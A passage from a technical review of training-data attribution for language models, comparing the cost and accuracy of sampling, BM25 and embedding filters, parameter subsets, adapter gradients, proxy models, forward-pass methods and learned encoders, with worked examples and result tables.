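All these methods still have to compute every gradient once. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of LoRIF and note that the pass can take substantial compute for language models, which typically train for only a few epochs. They shortened the pass by cutting off long examples, so the text beyond the limit received no score. Their two large stores cover only fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

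Stored gradients also apply to only one checkpoint, because they depend on the model's parameters, which change with further training. A fine-tuned version needs a new pass over the same text, and a method that compares several checkpoints from one training run needs a pass for each. *Traceprop* points out that these passes repeat work, because training already computed a gradient for each example and then discarded it.

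For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, better compression can reduce the 52 petabytes of storage many times over, but computing each new store would still cost most of the roughly $3.5 million in GPU time.

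## Can most of the training data be skipped?

Even with a gradient store, each checkpoint needs one full pass over the training data. Scoring only 1% of the data takes about 1% of the computation, but the skipped examples get no score.

There are two ways to choose which training examples to score. A random sample gives every example the same chance of inclusion and can be reused for any number of queries. A filter picks a shortlist for each query using a similarity measure that takes little compute, such as the number of shared words, and the attribution method computes gradients only for that shortlist.

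Researchers also sample data to fit the Hessian, but this doesn't reduce the number of training gradients they need for scoring. Ruis and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to 100,000 random documents for each model, then scored 5 million. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, tried to improve this kind of sample for a small image classifier. By choosing images according to the classifier's own predictions, they matched the best result from random sampling with 900 images instead of 1,300.

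### How likely is a sample to contain the top example?

A random sample of a fraction p of the training examples contains the most influential one with probability p. It contains at least one of the top 100 with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 63% for a 1% sample. The most influential example in a 1% sample ranks, on average, about 100th in the full dataset.

How much influence this loses depends on how steeply the scores fall from the 1st rank to the 100th. Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million random sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model and studied the top 500 scores. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores better than the other distributions they tried. Under a power law, the share of scores above a value x falls as a fixed power of x, so very large scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

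The paper is inconsistent about what its exponent, α, means. Its printed formula makes the share of scores above x proportional to x^(−α), so the standard deviation is infinite only if α is 2 or less. But the paper describes the standard deviations for three queries as infinite while giving their α as 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. That description fits another common convention, in which the probability density is proportional to x^(−α) and the share of scores above x to x^(−(α−1)), because the standard deviation is then infinite for any α up to 3. The calculations below use this convention.

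*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the same convention and derives how the largest value in a sample of n grows:

**expected largest value ∝ n^(1/(α−1))**

For the shutdown query, α is 2.28 and the power is 0.78, so a sample ten times as large should have a top score about six times as high. For the queries with exponents of 2.1 and 2.57, the factors are about 8 and 4. If the printed formula were correct, the factor for the shutdown query would be only 2.7.

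| Share of data sampled | Chance of including the top example | Chance of including any of the top 100 | Expected largest score, relative to the full dataset (α = 2.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% |

A power law fitted to a sample cannot hold for arbitrarily large scores. A sample of ten million 512-token sequences is about 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. For the shutdown query, the formula predicts that the top score in the whole corpus would be about 500 times the top score in such a sample. If the sample's top score were 0.1, the corpus would contain a sequence with a score of about 50, and adding one copy of it would multiply the probability of the completion by more than 10²¹. This is not believable, so the scores must level off somewhere beyond the range of the fit. The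 fit is still good reason to expect higher scores outside the sample, but it doesn't reliably estimate how high they go.

### Averages, shares and heavy tails

A random sample works much better for questions about groups of documents. Suppose 20% of the most influential documents come from one website. Among the top 500 documents in the sample, about 100 should come from that site, with a typical error of 9 documents. The estimated share is therefore usually within about 2 percentage points of the true share, even if the sample misses the most influential document.

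Ruis and colleagues compared sources of data in this way. For reasoning questions, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected from their share of the pretraining data.

An average of the scores themselves is less reliable, because a few documents can dominate it. Suppose 999 documents each have an influence of 0.001 and one has an influence of 1. The true average is about 0.002. A random sample of 100 documents has a 90% chance of missing the large one, which gives an average of 0.001, and a 10% chance of including it, which gives about 0.011.

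Averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces the error by a factor of 10 if the scores have a finite standard deviation, but by a factor of only about 2.7 if they follow a power law with α = 2.28. Real scores in a finite corpus do have a finite standard deviation, but the error can still shrink this slowly until the sample is large enough to include the highest scores. For the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence.

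The risk also depends on the question. Ruis and colleagues found that the amount of influence at a given rank varied more between factual questions than between reasoning questions. They concluded that factual answers depend more on specific, infrequent documents, so whether a sample contains the important ones is more a matter of chance. One of their factual questions was when the Beinecke Library opened, a date that few documents are likely to mention.

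The researchers also considered whether sampling could explain their main result, that models draw on documents showing a procedure rather than documents containing the answer. The models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. But the researchers found documents in the sample that contained steps of the answers to 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and these did not rank among the 500 most influential. This makes the sampling explanation less likely, but a random sample cannot rule out a rare, highly influential document elsewhere in the corpus.

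### Filtering by shared words

Grosse and colleagues first tried a filter based on TF-IDF, a standard text-search technique that gives more weight to rare words. For each query, they kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores and computed gradients only for those.

Their formula is a variant of BM25 that ignores how often a token appears in a document. With this simplification, a document's score is the sum of the weights of the query's tokens that it contains. If C is the number of documents in the corpus and c is the number that contain the token, the weight is

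log((C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1)

In a corpus of a million documents, a token that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2. One rare shared token therefore counts as much as 13 common ones.

To judge the filter, the researchers used the fitted power laws to estimate how many random sequences they would need to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. The estimate varied between queries but was about 5 million for most. For their remaining experiments, they dropped the filter and scanned at least 10 million random sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, sharing the pass between queries.

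The estimate is sensitive to the scores that the random sequences have to match. With α = 2.28, finding ten sequences with scores twice as high would take 12 million random sequences instead of 5 million.

For a single query, computing gradients for a shortlist of 10,000 examples takes 1/500 of the computation needed for a random sample of 5 million. But each query needs its own shortlist, and the same random sample can be used for every query. If the shortlists do not overlap, both methods need 5 million gradients for 500 queries, and the random sample takes less computation for any more than that. Saved gradients are also easier to reuse if they come from a random sample, since a new query will usually have a different shortlist.

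The 5-million estimate also implies that the filter missed many sequences that match its top ten. If 5 million random sequences contain ten such matches, a hypothetical corpus of 500 million should contain about 1,000, and the filter would have found only ten of them. The number missed grows in proportion to the size of the corpus.

### What does a word filter miss?

A word filter is least suitable when the influential text shares a theme with the query but few words. In the shutdown case, the top-scoring sequence from the unfiltered scan was the science-fiction scene with Hal. The top one from the filtered data also matched the theme, but it was a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with a chronic illness, in which Depression asks whether they can just stop breathing.

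In another of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant is asked whether its helpfulness and harmlessness modules should trade favours, and it replies that this would encourage a race to the bottom. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequence was a comment about parody that contained the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was a discussion of how to design a cleaning robot's objectives so that it explores without causing damage. A word filter could easily miss the robot discussion, though it would easily find the parody comment.

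This suggests that word filters miss more as models grow, at least for abstract queries. For simple facts, the trend may be the opposite. Chang and colleagues found that the passages their gradient method ranked highest were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text.

Even for factual questions, however, influential documents can be in a different language from the question. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in highly influential documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Names and dates in these documents might still match those in the question, but most other words would not.

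Filtering also makes it harder to compare queries. Grosse and colleagues point out that if two queries have different influential sequences, the difference could come from the model or from the filter, which selected different candidates for each query.

### How many influential examples survive a filter?

Recall is the share of the most influential examples that remain after filtering. Measuring it requires scoring the full dataset at least once, so the evidence comes from small datasets.

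Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, filtered by embedding similarity instead of shared words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. They took the embeddings from the final layer of the model under study, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on about 390,000 sentence pairs, and kept the training examples nearest to the query. The nearest 50,000 included close to 60% of the most influential examples found by searching the full dataset, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20%.

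The filter cut the time for one query from more than two hours to 11 minutes. A faster inverse-Hessian calculation and four GPUs reduced it to 1.5 minutes, more than 80 times faster than without the filter. But both faster times are for a shortlist of 1,000 examples. Since the nearest 1,000 are a subset of the nearest 5,000, that shortlist's recall can be no higher than 20%.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compares BM25 with EK-FAC influence for language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each method ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. BM25's top 1,000 contained 28% of the top 100 by influence, and its top 20,000 contained about 65%.

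| Filter | Examples kept | Share of dataset kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 | 1.3% | about 20% |
| Embedding similarity (Guo and colleagues) | 50,000 | 13% | about 60% |
| BM25 (Anders and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1% | 28% |
| BM25 (Anders and colleagues) | 20,000 | 20% | about 65% |

A random sample's expected recall equals the share of the dataset it keeps, so both filters did much better than chance. But both lost most of the influential examples when they kept around 1% of the data. Each filter's two rows can be compared with each other, but not directly with the other filter's rows, because the models, tasks and datasets differ. Both studies ranked examples by the absolute size of their influence, so the top examples can include some that made the model's output less likely.

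The average also hides large differences between queries. The BM25 and influence rankings agreed almost completely near the top for some queries and not at all for others.

Anders and colleagues propose using BM25 to choose candidates and influence to rank them. To test this, they mixed BM25's top 100 documents for each query with 100 random ones. Influence scored the BM25 document higher in about 83% of pairs, so a BM25 shortlist contains many documents with above-average influence. When they mixed influence's top 100 with random documents and scored them by BM25, the influential document scored higher in only 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This second result bears on recall, and the researchers acknowledge that BM25 may miss a considerable portion of influence's top 100.

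These tests are also easier than filtering a pretraining corpus. Keeping 10,000 of the 365 million passages in C4 would mean keeping 0.003% of them, and no one has measured recall for a filter that strict.

Other studies use a filter without measuring its recall. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) used BM25 to choose five candidates for each query from 988 examples, which reduced the number of gradient comparisons by over 99%. The queries were rewritten training examples, and the shortlist always included the original, so the experiment tests how well gradients rank the shortlist, not what the filter misses. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used a nearest-neighbour filter to choose examples for training a faster ranking model, and reports no significant drop in performance from filtering. Scoring 10,000 candidates instead of 100,000 reduced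 the time per query from 2 hours to 15 minutes.

### Stating a fact or changing the answer

Whether a filter loses something important also depends on what the user is looking for. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a text-embedding model, on factual queries. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all of C4.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how well each method finds texts that state the fact. A query scores 1 if the first such text is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and MRR is the average over all queries. Tail-patch scores measure the effect of the top ten texts on the model.

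| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding texts that state the fact, but TrackStar's texts had more than twice the effect on the model that theirs did. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state each fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, less than TrackStar's texts did. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar's first passage says he was born in Amsterdam, which supports the answer "Dutch" without stating it.

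These results are a strong argument against using BM25 alone to measure influence. They are less informative about BM25 as a first step, because they compare only the top ten texts from each method. A BM25 shortlist of 10,000 texts might include many of TrackStar's top ten, especially since 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

BM25's advantage at finding facts does not hold everywhere. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) searched 5,473 training examples for those expressing a given fact. BM25's top 50 results contained 35% of those examples, compared with 50% for LESS, a method that compares gradients from small adapter layers added to the model. A plain embedding model found 28%.

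How the query is built matters too. Sindlinger and colleagues compared BM25 with three influence methods at recovering training sentences with a particular grammatical construction. They ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for a correct query and an incorrect one. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", all of BM25's top ten sentences had the construction, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. The correct and incorrect queries differ in a single word, such as "himself" and "herself", which a keyword search can match directly. For sentences such as "There are few cars", influence methods reached 86%, more than BM25.

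This study scored a random sample of 5 million sentences, but for each factual query the researchers added every sentence they had identified as supporting that fact. The factual results therefore measure how well the methods rank relevant sentences that are present, not how often a random sample would contain them.

Some systems use only similarity to link outputs to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose attribution tool retrieves the training passages with embeddings most similar to an output. Such a tool can help a user find related text, but it does not estimate the effect of removing a passage, as influence functions do, and the model's developers do not claim that it does.

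### Small candidate sets can flatter a method

A method that works on a shortlist may fail on a full corpus. Earlier tests of fact tracing included only 300 irrelevant sentences per query. In that setting, Chang and colleagues obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with TRAK. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

The number of candidates was not the only cause of TRAK's failure. Ranking by the cosine similarity of gradients, without a Hessian, reached 0.266 on the same 19.6 million sentences. The researchers attribute the failure largely to the type of gradient TRAK uses and to its lack of normalisation. With millions of candidates, a small fraction of irrelevant sentences with inflated scores is enough to fill the top ranks. A filter can improve a noisy method's results by removing many of these sentences, but the method's accuracy on the shortlist is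 then a poor guide to its accuracy on the full corpus.

A random sample can help show what a filter has missed. Suppose a filter shortlists 10,000 documents from a corpus of 100 million, and a user scores the shortlist and a random million of the rest. If three of the random documents score higher than the tenth-best on the shortlist, there are probably about 300 documents like them outside it. If none do, there could still be as many as 300, since a 1% sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The check needs 100 times as many gradients as the shortlist, but the same gradients can be reused for many queries.

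## Can a cheaper computation replace the full gradient?

Filtering or sampling the training data leaves most examples without a score. The alternative is to score every example using less computation than its full gradient requires. Researchers have tried gradients for only some of the parameters, gradients from a smaller model, and scores that need no training gradients.

A full gradient takes 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass, 2 for carrying derivatives back through the model, and 2 for forming the parameter gradient. The saving from a substitute depends on which of these steps it avoids.

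### Keeping only some of the parameters

Leaving out parameters shortens the gradient, which saves memory and disk space. It saves less computation, because the forward pass still has to run through every layer to compute the loss, and the backward pass has to run from the output down to the lowest layer that the method keeps.

| Parameters kept | Operations per model parameter and token |
|---|---|
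| All | 6 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers only, if they hold two thirds of the parameters | 5.3 |
| First layer only | about 4 |
| Last layer only | about 2 |

Using only the last layer's gradient saves the most computation, and it was a common shortcut before influence functions were applied to large language models. But Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread fairly evenly across the layers of a language model. In the lowest and highest layers, influence was greater for texts that share wording with the query, and in the middle layers it was greater for texts that share more abstract patterns. A last-layer score is therefore likely to miss texts such as the science-fiction scene with Hal. Grosse and colleagues computed their scores over all the MLP layers, which saves little computation.

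Hinterleitner and colleagues looked for the most informative parts of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They divided it into 113 weight matrices and repeatedly added to their selection the matrix that most improved accuracy on a retrieval task. In this task, the gradient of a rewritten training example has to be closer to the gradient of its original than to those of four similar examples.

When another model had paraphrased the whole example, the full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time, and the gradient for a subset with less than 5% of the parameters did so 99.8% of the time. When the model under study had written its own answer to a paraphrased prompt, accuracy was 21.8% with the full gradient, barely above the 20% expected by chance, and about 36% with the best subset.

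The result suggests that some parts of the gradient add noise to this task. It is weaker evidence about influence, because the original example may not be the one that most affected the model's own answer. The procedure also chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same task, which probably makes the subset look better than it is. Early and late layers did best on the model's own answers. This fits the earlier finding that those layers are sensitive to wording, since an original and its paraphrase are likely to share many words.

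The selection took about 4 GPU-hours, compared with 158 for a random projection to 1% of the gradient's length. However, 1% of this gradient is about 12 million numbers, far more than the 65,536 that TrackStar stores for each passage. The search also needed gradients for all 113 matrices, so the chosen subset can reduce gradient computation only when it is used on further data.

Using a small subset of the parameters is easier to justify when the question concerns a specific part of the network. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the training data behind individual attention heads, including induction heads, which detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. They used only that head's parameters and replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well the head performs its function. When they retrained models with 14 to 160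 million parameters without the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, the heads appeared later. Removing random examples had almost no effect.

They also applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and report that its running time grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This is plausible for the steps that involve only one head, but the time for the forward and backward passes still grows with the size of the whole model. Even for the small models, scoring the full pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the data from the period of training in which the heads emerged.

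### Gradients of small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. Only B and A are trained. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradients for the adapter are

∇_B L = GAᵀ and ∇_A L = BᵀG.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a rank-16 adapter has about 242,000 parameters, so its gradient has 187 times fewer entries than the full one. The computation falls only from 6 operations per parameter per token to a little over 4, because the derivatives still have to pass through the whole model.

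The adapter's gradient also omits any part of G that the two thin matrices don't cover. Suppose G has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and A is the single row (2, −1). Then GAᵀ is (0, 0), so the example seems to have no influence through B, no matter how large its full gradient is.

Two attribution methods, LESS and DataInf, use adapters in this way. LESS ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their adapter gradients and the query's, usually at several checkpoints. DataInf adds an inverse Hessian, using a formula that avoids iteration. Kachler and colleagues tested both on a model with 1 billion parameters. In their fact search, the top 50 results contained 47% of the relevant examples for DataInf and 50% for LESS. In a search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat examples, DataInf did much worse than LESS and worse than a keyword search.

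Neither method was fast. The fact search covered only 5,473 training examples, but LESS took 43 minutes and DataInf took 107.

### Using a smaller model

Using a smaller model reduces every part of the computation, including the forward pass. By the rule of six, scoring a corpus with a model a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the operations. The scores describe the smaller model, known as a proxy, so they are useful for studying the larger model only if the training data affects both in similar ways.

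Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and found that the collections that helped the small models usually helped the largest one too. The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much compute to train. On some tests the correlation was high even though the small models did no better than guessing.

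The correlation was weaker for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters, on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Individual SQuAD questions were also harder to predict than items from a sentence-completion test.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from the largest network reached an LDS of 0.21, and those from networks up to 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. The drop was small, but even the largest network's ranking was weak, and they caution that better attribution methods might depend more on model size. When they used proxies to choose pretraining data for a language model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used a quarter of the large model's compute.

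Grosse and colleagues found stronger evidence against scoring with a smaller model. For the shutdown query, the 810-million-parameter model's top texts matched the reply's words, while the 52-billion-parameter model's matched its theme. Scoring with the smaller model would take about 1/64 of the computation, but it would return the text about Anglican bishops instead of the scene with Hal. For some of their more sophisticated queries, sensible patterns appeared only in the largest models.

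These findings are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues compared the average effects of whole collections of text, in models with fewer than 810 million parameters, while Grosse and colleagues ranked individual texts for a single query. A proxy can correctly predict that adding Wikipedia helps a large model answer questions and still pick the wrong passages as the source of a particular answer.

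Grosse and colleagues in effect used their models as proxies for the larger assistant that wrote the reply, and they say they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant.

### Building a proxy from the target model

A proxy can be a compressed version of the target model rather than a separately trained model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. Their method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones.

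The usual method is SVD, which keeps the strongest components. In a small test network, SVD preserved the loss reasonably well, but the ranking of training examples by influence deteriorated much faster. IProX therefore weights each component by how strongly the layer's inputs use it and how sensitive the loss is to it.

For example, take a layer whose matrix has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Plain SVD limited to one component keeps the 3. But suppose the first input is typically 0.1 in size and the second is 1, and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs. Weighting each diagonal entry by its input size gives 0.3 and 2, so IProX keeps the second component.

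After compression, a short round of training brings the proxy's gradients and output probabilities closer to the target's. The researchers then used the proxy to choose the best 5% of a fine-tuning dataset, fine-tuned the target on that 5%, and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Model that scored the data for Llama3.2-3B | Parameters | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
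| Llama3.2-3B itself | 3 billion | 49.05% |
| IProX, light compression | 2.5 billion | 48.97% |
| IProX, medium compression | 1.8 billion | 47.94% |
| IProX, heavy compression | 1.3 billion | 47.54% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1 billion | 47.35% |

Scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model and 40 with Llama3.2-1B. IProX took 43 to 51 minutes, including the time to build the proxy. This saves more time than the parameter counts alone would explain, since the largest proxy has about five sixths as many parameters as the target.

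These accuracies test influence only indirectly. For Gemma3-4B, data selected with any of the three IProX proxies led to higher accuracy than data selected with the target model. A proxy that only reproduced the target's scores could not produce this gain, so high accuracy does not show that the proxy and target rank examples alike. Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of one comparison because its scores did not track influence computed from LoRA gradients closely enough.

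Compression also has a limit. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work found that model quality drops sharply when the rank falls below about 10% of the original, and the input and output embeddings are hard to compress. IProX can therefore make scoring perhaps two or three times as fast, but it cannot shrink a 52-billion-parameter model to 810 million parameters.

### Measuring influence with forward passes

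The influence score depends on the training gradient only through its dot product with one vector. This dot product is the rate at which the loss changes along that vector, so two loss measurements are enough to estimate it.

Let v be the query's inverse-Hessian-vector product, H⁻¹∇L(q). Move the model's parameters a small distance η against v, so that θ′ = θ − ηv. To a first approximation, the loss on a training example z becomes

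L(z, θ′) ≈ L(z, θ) − η ∇L(z)ᵀv.

Rearranging gives the influence score:

**[L(z, θ) − L(z, θ′)] / η ≈ ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(q)**

In the two-parameter example, v is (0.25, 1) and the training gradients are a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1). With η = 0.01, the loss on a falls by about 0.005 and the loss on b by about 0.01. Dividing by η gives 0.5 and 1, the same scores as before.

After a training step that makes the query more likely, the training examples whose loss falls most are the ones that would have helped the model most in predicting the query. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, call this symmetry mirrored influence. They tested it by retraining small image classifiers. For single examples and a simple model, the effect of training examples on test loss correlated with the reverse effect at 0.97 or higher. For groups of examples and a convolutional network, the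 correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98.

Forward-INF takes a few gradient steps on the query and compares each training example's loss before and after. By default, the steps make the query less likely, because a trained model already fits a typical query well and training on it further would change little. Forward-INF uses the query gradient without a Hessian, so it approximates the simple dot product of the query and training gradients, which can rank examples quite differently from scores that use the Hessian.

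If the step size is too small, rounding error can hide the change in loss, and if it is too large, the straight-line approximation fails. Suppose the loss on b has a curvature of 50 along v. With η = 0.01, the curvature adds 0.0025 to the loss, so the loss falls by only 0.0075 and the estimated score is 0.75 instead of 1. Ko and colleagues suggest tuning the steps on cases with a known answer, for example by using a training example as the query and checking that it ranks first.

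Taking one step in each direction removes most of this error. In the example, a step the other way raises the loss on b by 0.0125. The difference between the two losses is 0.02, and dividing it by 2η gives exactly 1. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a two-sided difference, with ten steps each way. The method also divides each entry of the query gradient by an estimate of that parameter's curvature, a much simpler correction than EK-FAC.

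### How well do forward-only scores work?

Forward-INF's most striking results come from finding duplicates. Ko and colleagues used training images as queries and searched the training set for the identical image. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF ranked the duplicate first every time and took 0.3 minutes per query. Influence functions with an iterative solver succeeded at most 45% of the time and took 10 to 72 minutes. But this task is easy for Forward-INF, because raising the loss on an image directly raises the loss on its copy.

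Ko and colleagues searched for training sentences that state the same fact as a query. Forward-INF reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for TracIn, which compared gradients from a single layer. Both methods had the same limited time, and Forward-INF could process about four times as much in it, so the scores reflect speed as well as accuracy.

Berdoz and colleagues traced sentences from a GPT-2-style model they had trained on Wikipedia abstracts back to training examples. They took one training step on the top ten examples from each method and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed, in either direction. The average change was 78% for their method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, about the same as for random examples. TrackStar did far better in Chang and colleagues' own tests on a larger model, so this may not be a fair test of gradient methods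 in general.

They also retrained a model on literary texts without the top-ranked examples for each of four queries. The loss on the queries rose more after removing their method's examples than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding model. This is direct evidence that the method finds influential examples, though it comes from few queries and a training set of only 2 million tokens. The method ranks examples by the absolute change in loss, so it does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

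### When does the advantage end?

Each query needs its own altered model and therefore its own forward pass over the training data. One more pass measures the original losses. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so K queries take 2(K + 1) operations per parameter per token. A gradient pass shared by all queries takes 6, plus the dot products, which add little computation for a moderate number of queries.

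| Queries | Forward passes only | Shared gradient pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 6 |
| 80 | 162 | 6 |

The forward-only method loses its advantage over the gradient pass at two queries. For the 80 questions that Ruis and colleagues scored in one pass, the one-sided version would take 27 times as much computation as the gradient pass. The two-sided version takes 4 operations per query, so it needs more computation than the gradient pass from the second query on. If the gradient pass skips the full parameter gradient and takes only 4 operations, even the one-sided version has no advantage for a single query.

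In practice, the limit on how many queries forward passes can handle faster than gradients depends on the software. Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients for a vision transformer took up to 10.9 times as long as a forward pass and 5.4 times as much memory. At that time ratio, forward passes would be faster for up to nine queries. Libraries that compute per-example gradients efficiently bring the ratio much closer to 3, and the limit back towards two.

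Forward passes compare more favourably in two situations. When many outputs share a behaviour, one altered model is enough, because the steps can follow the average gradient of all those outputs. When queries arrive one at a time, saving the original losses means each later query takes 2 operations instead of the 6 for a new gradient pass. Storing the gradients would avoid both kinds of pass, but it needs far more disk space than storing one loss per example.

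### Comparing internal representations

A forward pass also produces internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Unlike the losses of an altered model, the training examples' representations do not depend on the query, so one forward pass over the training data can serve any number of queries. RepSim, the version Li and colleagues tested, saves the final layer's representation of the last token in each training example and ranks the examples by how similar this representation is to the query's, measured by cosine similarity.

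For GPT-2 small, the saved representations took up 341 MiB, and scoring 487 queries took 0.15 seconds. But the LDS was 0.010, compared with 0.394 for EK-FAC, so the scores barely predicted the effects of retraining. On OLMo-3-7B, RepSim's tail-patch score was 0.14%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.99% for the larger LoRIF store.

The single-token formula for a linear layer, (a · a′)(g · g′), helps explain this. Similarity of representations roughly captures the first factor, which compares the layer's inputs, but not the second, which compares the output gradients. In the earlier example, both factors were 4 and the score was 16. If the query's output gradient had the opposite sign, the representations would be just as similar, but the score would be −16 and training on the example would make the query less likely.

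Representations are more useful for finding related text. In the fact search by Kachler and colleagues, RepSim had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for LESS, although its top 50 results contained fewer of the relevant examples. The choice of method can therefore change which data appears to matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the type that supports the claim they want to make.

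### Embeddings trained to imitate influence

An encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, can learn to place texts close together when one influences the other. Scoring a training example then takes one pass through the encoder, which can be much smaller than the model under study. The heavy computation is instead in preparing the encoder's training data, which requires computing or measuring influence for a set of examples.

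Retraining is one source of such data. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, an encoder that learns to predict which of two training subsets is more useful for a given test example. According to Kachler and colleagues, its training data comes from thousands of small training runs.

Influcoder is an encoder that learns from gradients. Its training data comes from computing adapter gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, then taking the cosine similarity of each pair. The encoder is trained so that the similarities between its embeddings reproduce the rankings given by the gradient similarities. With Qwen3-4B as the target model, a 68-million-parameter encoder scored examples 35 times faster than LoGRA on Qwen3-4B and 18 times faster than LoGRA on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy.

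Including its preparation, the encoder takes less computation than LESS on the smaller proxy after about 7,100 examples, and less than LoGRA after about 25,000. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of examples in a pretraining corpus. The table gives results for the search for toxic examples. It measures quality by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all 66 toxic examples rank first and about 0.007 for a random order.

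| Method | Quality | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 80 min |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 2.1 min, plus 4.1 min to prepare |
| Untrained encoder | 0.544 | 2.1 min |
| RepSim | 0.404 | 3.8 min |
| BM25 | 0.292 | not reported |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 84 min |

Influcoder nearly matched LESS in a small fraction of the time. The untrained encoder's results show that much of this performance comes from ordinary text similarity, at least for toxicity, which is often visible in the words.

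Influcoder learns to imitate scores computed from adapter gradients without an inverse Hessian, so even a perfect imitation would be a rough estimate of influence. The main test of its rankings averaged each training example's influence over 800 queries, so it gives little evidence about the ranking for any one query.

A learned predictor can do worse than a small proxy model. In the Llama3.2-3B experiments with IProX, data chosen by a small model trained to predict influence scores led to an average accuracy of 45.7%, below the 47.35% from using Llama3.2-1B as the proxy.

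Influcoder's most serious weakness is that its performance drops significantly on kinds of text missing from its training. Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGRA when the data could come from anywhere. Pretraining corpora are so varied that the encoder would need gradient scores from a broad sample, and even that would contain few examples of rare kinds of text. It is also unknown how much larger than the encoder the target model can be. Kachler and colleagues suspect that a very large model may respond to its training data in ways too complex for a small encoder to learn.

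## What do checkpoint-based methods save, and what do they add?

Influence functions use the model's parameters from one point in training, usually the end, while checkpoint-based methods use parameters saved at several points. The simplest checkpoint-based method needs no Hessian, but each checkpoint adds a gradient pass.

### Adding up the effect of each step

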